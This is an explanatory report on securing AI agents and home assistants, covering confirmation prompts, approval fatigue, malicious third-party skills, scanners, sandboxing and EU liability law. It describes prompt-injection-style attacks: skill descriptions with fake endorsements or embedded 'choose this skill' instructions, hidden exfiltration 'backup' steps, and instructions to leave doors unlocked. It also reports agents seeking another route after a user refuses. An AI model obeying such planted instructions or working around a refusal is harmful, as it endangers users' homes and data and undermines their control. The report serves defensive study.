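Developers can trigger confirmation requests with a fixed list like Google's, with a risk score, or by leaving the decision to the model. The last option is the least reliable. OpenAI tested Operator, its agent for using websites, on actions that should have needed the user's approval. Operator asked for approval in 94 per cent of cases, up from 92 per cent with the previous model, and in every case involving a financial transaction. A fixed rule on the tool call would trigger a request every time, as long as the developer had listed the action.

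In a long task, the timing of checks also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, people usually confirmed that there was an error, traced it back through the steps, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers then built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time, since frequent checks take up the user's attention and late ones leave more work to redo. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 per cent less time.

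Asking the user to confirm once, halfway through a task, suits mistakes that can be corrected. If the task is "get the house ready for our holiday", the check might catch a wrong heating schedule. It would not help if the agent had already unlocked a door, so the agent has to ask before unlocking one, whenever that comes in the task.

### Where the question appears and how long a yes lasts

A smart speaker can play the confirmation question aloud or send it to the owner's phone. The phone shows the exact action in writing, and a visitor in the kitchen can't use it to approve the action. But confirming by phone is slower, and some people who rely on voice control can't use a phone. The same fixed software should supply the question's text on either device, because the phone adds little protection if it shows the model's own description of the action.

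Most agents let users approve an action once or always. "Always" usually covers a whole tool, so someone who approves one email may have approved every later email to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) offers choices in between. Its system, ConLeash, describes each tool call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. A later call runs without asking the user only if it falls within the limits of an earlier approval on all four. Users can also set prohibitions that no approval overrides.

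At home, an owner could allow the hall thermostat to be set from 16 to 22 °C until midnight. A request for 20 °C would go through, and one for 23 °C would trigger a new question. On recorded agent sessions in the researchers' own benchmark, ConLeash let through 98.3 per cent of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4 per cent of calls that went beyond the user's consent. On 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to the usual buttons.

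Software should not automatically widen an agent's permissions just because the user keeps saying yes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. If an owner refuses to open the window, an agent trying to cool the room might propose opening the back door. The software could apply the refusal to the purpose as well as the window, and tell the agent to stop trying to let in air.

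### How often people say yes

Hossain and colleagues summarise three of the studies that documented careless approval long before AI agents. The first found that few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown during app installation. The second found that people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate, and the third that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

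The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too.

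Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

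Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. People would presumably take more care over their own front door, and "Unlock the front door now?" is much easier to judge than a line of code. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with a home assistant. Still, fatigue seems to be only part of the problem. The refusal rate was 17 per cent near the start, so most testers missed the danger before they had much time to get tired.

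*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to decide on every action and approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions.

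Some of those approvals were reasonable. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few would object to. Without that action, the rates are 32 and 61 per cent, so the gap remains. This does not fit the theory that fewer prompts make people more careful, because the group with rules saw 11 prompts on average and the other group saw 18. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected already. The comparison is imperfect, since people who chose "never" did not see those questions, and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the group with rules.

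### Last safeguard or empty habit

Supporters can argue that confirmation works when every other check has failed. A classifier may miss a planted instruction and a permission rule may allow the action, but the owner still knows whether they want the door open. All 16 people in the ConLeash study trusted its questions more than a model that decides for them. Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its auto mode also returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

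Critics reply that a safeguard is unreliable if people ignore it, and that frequent prompts lead people to turn it off. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often left users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could barely see or control.

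The critics have the better evidence on frequent prompts, but it is a stronger argument against asking about everything than against asking at all. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some rejections may only have been requests for changes, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, but users were evidently reading the plans. A household that gives 50 commands a day would get one question a day if only 2 per cent of commands needed confirmation.

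Automatic checks can reduce the number of questions further. Hossain and colleagues also tested letting their monitor block actions directly, without involving people. Unsafe actions carried out by one agent fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. They suggest asking people only when the monitor lacks evidence, and stating the missing fact. In a home, the question might be, "The bedroom sensor isn't responding. Is anyone in there?" The owner can answer that, and is less likely to say yes by reflex because neither answer sounds like simple permission.

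### Checking what the user perceived

*Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, June 2026) describes research showing that users of Google's Gemini could be led to approve actions without knowing it. SecurityWeek reported in *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* that Google had fixed the flaw by mid-November 2025.

Besides recording that the assistant asked a question and the user said yes, the software has to check that the user saw or heard that question. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were vulnerable to deception through an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to verify.

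Before unlocking a front door, fixed software could ask the user to confirm through a channel the model can't write to, and compare the wording of its question with the stored call before accepting an answer. It could also require the user to say "unlock front door" instead of "yes". This takes a second longer, but it shows that the speaker knew which action they were approving, whereas "yes" could be the answer to almost anything. Someone whose speech the assistant often misunderstands could tap a button labelled with the same words instead. If a loud television drowns out the question and nobody replies, the request should expire and the door should stay locked.

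## Screening and confining third-party skills

A confirmation question covers one action, but a user who installs a third-party skill accepts a stranger's instructions or code, usually without reading any of it, for every later task that uses the skill. Marketplaces therefore try to screen skills before users install them, and some developers also limit what installed skills can do.

### How a description wins the job

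An AI agent usually chooses for itself which skill to use. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. At the start of a session, the agent reads a short header from each installed agent skill, including its name and description. If a user's request matches a description in meaning, the agent loads the skill's full instructions. It then runs any code that the instructions call for.

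A skill's author writes its description, and so can influence the agent before any code runs. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) measured this influence in *Agent Skill Security*, using 177 honest skills with overlapping functions and 440 user requests. Software shortlisted the five skills whose descriptions were closest in meaning to a request. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then picked one based on the names, descriptions and declared permissions, without seeing the instructions inside the skills.

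When the shortlist included a malicious skill with invented ratings and endorsements, the model picked it 45.6 per cent of the time (68 of 149). The rate was 27.3 per cent when the description made false claims, such as that the skill was faster or worked only locally, and 4.7 per cent when it contained an instruction to choose the skill. Picking at random from five skills would give 20 per cent.

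An attacker can also crowd the shortlist. Badhe and colleagues added several near-copies of one malicious skill and had a language model tune their descriptions. At least one copy reached the shortlist for 91.8 per cent of requests. A filter reduced this to 26.6 per cent, but it also rejected 158 of the 177 honest skills, because ordinary words such as "post" triggered it. Rewriting the descriptions in neutral language worked better, cutting the success rate of invented endorsements to 8.7 per cent.

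### On a server or inside the agent

A voice skill's code runs on its author's server, so it can't read files in the home. But the platform can't see the code, and the author can replace it at any time after approval.

An agent skill is easier to inspect because the user's computer holds a copy, which anyone can read and check for changes. It is also more dangerous to run because its code often has all of the user's permissions.

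Many malicious agent skills get around inspection by fetching their harmful part later. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills, 118 of which were set up to download and run code from elsewhere. A skill's author can change that code after a reviewer has approved the package, as with a voice skill.

### What Alexa's reviewers approved

Amazon and Google review voice skills before publishing them. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) tested this review by submitting skills that broke the companies' own rules. Amazon approved all 234 it received, and Google approved 148, or 39 per cent of those it received.

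According to *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon*, the researchers removed their test skills and then used bad reviews to find 825 other rule-breaking skills in Alexa's store. The article argues that the threat may be overblown, because Amazon rechecks skills after publication, especially those for children, and can remove them at any time.

*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) describes the review of the 234 skills as largely manual, with little testing of spoken replies. Adding reviewers would help only to a limited extent, because a skill that offers three possible replies at each of ten turns has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible conversations, and a reviewer who tries a dozen will miss almost all of them. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that the platforms' architecture makes certification intractable and that stores that look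 like phone app stores give users misplaced confidence.

*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) analysed 90,194 Alexa skills from stores in seven countries. The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021) reports the study's main findings that an attacker could publish a skill under any developer's name and change the server code after approval to trick users into revealing sensitive information. Only 24.2 per cent of the skills had a privacy policy. Among skills that used Alexa's permissions to access sensitive data, 23.3 per cent did not fully disclose the types of data they requested.

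Ruhr-Universität Bochum reported that Amazon had confirmed some of these problems and was working on countermeasures, which the university did not list. *SkillScanner* (2023) reports that Amazon removed rule-breaking skills after researchers reported them. It also identified 14 skills that lacked a privacy policy or used an invalid name during development but had the fault corrected in their published versions, so Amazon's review may have caught some simple errors.

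Changes after approval are harder to control. The 2021 survey recommended that platforms inspect the server code and repeat the review whenever it changes. There appears to be no public evidence that Amazon has gained access to this code, and outside companies still run their own servers for Alexa+ add-ons. *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023) still listed changes after certification among the known gaps.

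### How many agent skills are malicious

Anthropic introduced agent skills in Claude Code in October 2025, and by January 2026 two community registries listed nearly 100,000. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 of them and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 with suspicious instructions or code. They ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and recorded its use of files, programs and the network. Two researchers then examined the remaining 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of those collected.

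More than half of the 157 skills came from a single source. Of the 632 weaknesses the researchers labelled in these skills, 84 per cent were in the written instructions and 8.5 per cent in the code. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

The true number of malicious skills was probably higher, because each test run could last only 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious and judged 1.9 per cent to be attacks that the test had missed. That rate would add about 80 to the total. Another 93.2 per cent contained triggers that had not gone off during the test, and the researchers did not establish how many of those skills would have done harm.

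In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that scanners that look at skills in isolation greatly overstate the risk. Marketplace scanners flagged from 3.8 to 41.9 per cent of skills. When five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those 8,402 skills, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner, and only 33 had flags from all five.

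The researchers then took 2,887 cases that two tools had both flagged and had a language model compare each skill with the software project it came from. A skill that reads passwords looks suspicious on its own but makes sense in a password manager. Only 15 cases (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious.

This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but 0.52 per cent is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. It may also be too low, because an attacker can write a project that matches the skill. The comparison left out ClawHub, a marketplace where two other teams found hundreds of malicious skills. Two reviewers checked 18 of the projects by hand and considered all of them harmless, but a sample that small would contain no malicious projects about one time in 20 even if 15 per cent of such projects were malicious.

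Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 available on ClawHub in April 2026, or 0.95 per cent. Two publishers accounted for 88 per cent of the malicious skills. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 remained in the registry's records, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

Published rates vary so widely mainly because researchers count different things. A defective skill has a weakness, such as a password left in a file, which its author may have introduced by accident. A suspicious skill matches a pattern common in attacks. A confirmed malicious skill is one that somebody has examined and found to be deliberately harmful. Zhao and colleagues cite figures from the security company Snyk for one set of 3,984 skills, of which 1,467 had at least one security problem, 534 had a critical one, and 76 carried confirmed malicious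 content.

| What the researchers counted | Skills examined | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective: at least one problem (Snyk) | 3,984 | 36.8 |
| Defective: at least one vulnerability (an earlier study, cited by Holzbauer and colleagues) | 31,132 | 26.1 |
| Suspicious to at least one of five scanners (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 27,111 | 31.0 |
| Suspicious before any test run (Liu and colleagues) | 98,380 | 4.4 |
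| Confirmed malicious (Snyk) | 3,984 | 1.9 |
| Confirmed malicious (Zhao and colleagues) | 66,157 | 0.95 |
| Confirmed malicious (Liu and colleagues) | 98,380 | 0.16 |

The malicious share also depends on the size of the registry. In early 2026, one campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this was roughly 20 per cent of the registry. Zhao and colleagues cite a count of 824 when the registry had more than 10,700 skills, which is less than 8 per cent. These registries mainly serve coding and office agents, so the rates may not hold for skills that control homes.

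### Reading a skill before it runs

Static analysis examines a skill without running it. Zhao and colleagues describe a malicious skill whose instructions for editing a presentation include a mandatory "backup" step. The instruction looks routine, and the step's script only uploads a file, as many legitimate scripts do. Together, the instruction and the script send the user's presentation to an outsider's server.

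To detect such combinations, Zhao and colleagues' scanner uses a language model to translate each instruction into a simple program statement, such as "read this file" or "send this data", and joins these statements to the skill's code in a single graph. It then applies fixed rules to trace each piece of data through the graph, and raises an alarm if, for example, a private file reaches an outside server. Averaged over five language models, the scanner caught 95.2 per cent of 117 malicious skills, and 80.2 per cent of its alarms were correct. The test set also held 117 harmless skills, so the scanner must have flagged nearly a quarter of those. On ClawHub, about one in four of the skills it flagged turned out to be malicious.

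A language model can also review the whole package and judge whether it is malicious. Guo and colleagues built *MalSkillBench* to test such reviewers alongside simpler scanners. It contains 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 are real and 27 come from other tools' test suites. A language model wrote the other 3,214 by adding known kinds of attack to ordinary skills, and the researchers kept only those whose attack showed up in a test run.

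The best of 12 scanner set-ups came from the software company Sentry and used a language model. It caught 98.4 per cent of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones. If 1 per cent of a marketplace's skills were malicious, only about 1 in 25 of the scanner's alarms would be correct. The table shows four other set-ups.

| Scanner | All malicious skills caught (%) | Real malicious skills caught (%) | False alarms among 4,000 |
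|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7 | 98.2 | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6 | 74.0 | 620 |
| Snyk | 28.7 | 77.2 | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6 | 87.9 | 4 |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, looks excellent on the real skills but poor on the full set. It does well on the real skills because 87 per cent of them delivered malware of a kind antivirus programs recognise, often through a fake program that the user or agent supposedly had to install first. It caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole passwords or keys. A marketplace that chose its scanner based only on past attacks could miss new kinds of attack.

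Most scanners were worse at detecting malicious instructions than malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 per cent of skills with malicious code but 74.8 per cent of those with malicious instructions. In a home, a skill could instruct the model to leave the back door unlocked without containing any suspicious code.

The benchmark is also weakest on such instructions. They may leave no trace in the computer's activity, so the benchmark often relied on a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether the attack had worked. Two of the scanners used the same model and may make the same mistakes.

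Some owners won't want to send a skill's files to an outside company for review. Ou and colleagues built SkillLite, which uses small models that can run locally. Ordinary code first collects security-relevant actions from the whole package. The model then infers the skill's purpose and checks whether each action fits it. SkillLite's F1 score was 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* but 0.807 on a harder test with malicious skills from real registries. A review took less than half a minute.

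### Trying a skill out

A skill that does harm only in certain circumstances, such as when nobody is home, can pass a test that doesn't reproduce them. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) therefore tailors the test conditions to each skill. A language model first lists what the skill could affect, such as files, stored memories or websites. The system then writes realistic user requests, places suitable files and fake passwords in a sandbox, and runs an agent with the skill. It judges the skill from a record of what the agent did.

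In a test on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, this method caught 44 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the harmless ones, an accuracy of 90 per cent. The best static scanner was 77 per cent accurate. A version of that scanner that used a language model caught 49 malicious skills but also flagged 45 harmless ones.

Lan and Xiao also had 20 malicious skills rewritten repeatedly to look more innocent. The static scanners mostly failed after one or two rounds, while the trial runs still caught 19 or 20. But the attacker in this test kept whichever versions best fooled the static scanners. A fairer comparison would also include skills rewritten to fool the trial runs, for example by doing nothing malicious until the test was over.

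*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent is already using a malicious skill. It gives agents ordinary requests, such as editing a document, in 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. All dangerous effects went to fake accounts and servers. The table shows how many of the 91 attacks succeeded when the model had only basic tools and when it ran inside a full agent product.

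| Model | Basic tools | Full product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 33 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 72 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43 | 64 (Codex CLI) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 54 (Codex CLI) |

The most attacks, 75, succeeded against Kimi K2.6, which the researchers tested only with basic tools. Many runs with basic tools ended before the harmful step, and 56 of Haiku's were inconclusive. Sonnet reached more of the attacks in Claude Code and also refused more, 56 compared with 30 with basic tools, so the full products didn't necessarily make models less careful. Newer models may do better, but the differences within each row show that a model's safety result doesn't carry over to every product built on it.

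The agents often completed the user's task and treated the harmful step as part of it. Attacks that changed settings or connected services were among the most successful because they looked like normal setup. They resemble the steps for connecting a skill to a home's devices.

Zhuang and colleagues also ran six scanners on the same skills beforehand. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91. The researchers' own reviewer, a language model with instructions based on known attacks on agents, flagged 80, and the next best flagged 50.

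### Signatures and updates

A digital signature shows that a package came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest, but it can expose a change of owner. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in marketplace listings that pointed to seven abandoned projects on GitHub, and one of those skills had 2,032 downloads. A stranger could register the old names and supply different files to anyone who installed the skills. A marketplace would reject those files if it required the original publisher's signature, and would never fetch them if it kept its own copy of each skill.

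Marketplaces also need to review updates, since an attacker can build trust with a harmless first version. Badhe and colleagues tested a system that rejects an update if it comes from a different publisher, has an old version number, or needs unapproved components. It flags new high-risk permissions and tools for review. It also flags an update if the cosine similarity between the old and new instructions is too low. Amazon's patent describes using the same measure to match requests with operations.

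With a threshold of 0.80, the system caught all 100 malicious updates but also flagged 37 of 100 honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 cut the false alarms to 5, and the system still caught every malicious update. The test was limited, however, because only 20 of the malicious updates relied on changed instructions, and none of those scored above 0.46. A single harmful sentence added to long instructions would probably score much higher and could get through.

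None of this helps with a voice skill whose author changes the code on the server, because the author never submits an update. The platform would have to keep testing the live service.

### Permissions and isolation

Because screening will miss some unsafe skills, the system also has to limit what a skill can do while it runs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) does this for MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to outside tools and data. Many of these servers run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions. In AgentBound, each server has a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, and it runs in an isolated environment that gives it access to nothing else.

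In one of their examples, a server presented as providing Google Maps secretly contacts an attacker's address. If the manifest allows only Google's address, the connection fails even when nobody has recognised the attack.

Bühler and colleagues studied the 296 most popular MCP servers and showed that software can write manifests from a server's source code. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9 per cent correct without changes. Enforcing the manifests' limits added an average of 0.6 milliseconds. But a manifest written from malicious code may list whatever the attack needs, so someone still has to compare the list with the server's purpose.

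Isolation also can't prevent misuse of a permission the server legitimately holds. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports a similar limit for per-call permissions, which can't detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination.

AgentBound protects a computer's files, programs and network connections. A home would also need permissions for devices, which the device controller could enforce. The platform can't isolate a voice skill in this way, so it can only limit what it sends to the skill and what the skill's reply can trigger.

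### A weather skill that asks for the blinds

Suppose an owner installs a weather skill that promises forecasts and "a cooler home". It asks for internet access, the home's location, the position of the window blinds and permission to move them. Access to the blinds could have a legitimate purpose, since lowering them on a hot day keeps a room cool, but raised blinds let a burglar see who is in and what is worth stealing. A human or model reviewer should treat this access as unexpected for a weather skill and ask for a reason, without assuming that the skill is malicious.

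| Request | Needed for a forecast? | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Yes | The forecast provider's address only |
| Location | Roughly | The town, not the street address |
| Position of the blinds | No | Refuse, because blinds that never move suggest an empty home |
| Control of the blinds | No | Refuse, or allow only lowering the living room blinds by day |

The simplest solution is to give the skill no direct access to the blinds. It returns the day's maximum temperature as a number, and a routine the owner wrote lowers the living room blinds if the number is above 28. The orchestrator discards anything else in the reply. The skill could still darken the living room by reporting a falsely high temperature, but it couldn't raise the bedroom blinds.

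If the owner gives the skill limited control, the action gate has to check the skill's permissions rather than the assistant's, or the assistant becomes a confused deputy. As *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* points out, describing an operation as useful in a tool description doesn't authorize anyone to run it. If the forecast text contains an instruction to raise the bedroom blinds, its provenance label shows that it came from the skill, and the gate can refuse.

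A trial run of a skill that responds to heat should include a hot day in an empty home, when the skill is most likely to act and nobody is there to notice what it does. If an update requests a new permission, such as control of the windows, the platform should keep the old version running until the owner agrees.

### Who answers for a harmful skill

The skill's author, the marketplace, the assistant's maker and the device's maker may share responsibility for the harm a skill causes. Two European Union laws adopted in 2024 cover much of this responsibility.

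The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. As adopted, it has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, starting with a warning within 24 hours. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must design products securely, take due care with third-party components and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that is normally at least five years. The Act classes general-purpose smart-home assistants and smart door locks as "important" products. Makers of these products may assess their own compliance if they follow recognised standards. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor.

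It is less clear how the Act applies to skills. It covers remote processing that a product needs to function, but only if the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design, so an independent author's server for a voice skill probably doesn't qualify. The Act also defines software as computer code, so it may not cover an agent skill that consists only of written instructions, although most of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues labelled were in such instructions. The Act exempts free and open-source software shared outside commercial activity.

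The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws due by the same date. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. Courts can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence, and can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover an invasion of privacy alone, so a household couldn't claim compensation just because a stranger had looked in through its raised blinds.

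A manufacturer can be liable for a third party's component if it authorised or consented to integrating that component. A company that approves a skill and connects it to its assistant may therefore find it hard to blame the skill's author alone. If a defect in the product contributed to the damage, the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because an attacker also contributed.

A marketplace that only lists skills is less exposed to liability. It can be liable if an average consumer would think the skill came from the marketplace or a trader under its control, and if the marketplace fails to identify a responsible business within a month of a request. The two accounts that published most of ClawHub's malicious skills had usernames that don't identify anyone. A household harmed by a skill from such an account might be able to claim only against the assistant's maker, and would then have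 to show that the assistant itself was defective.
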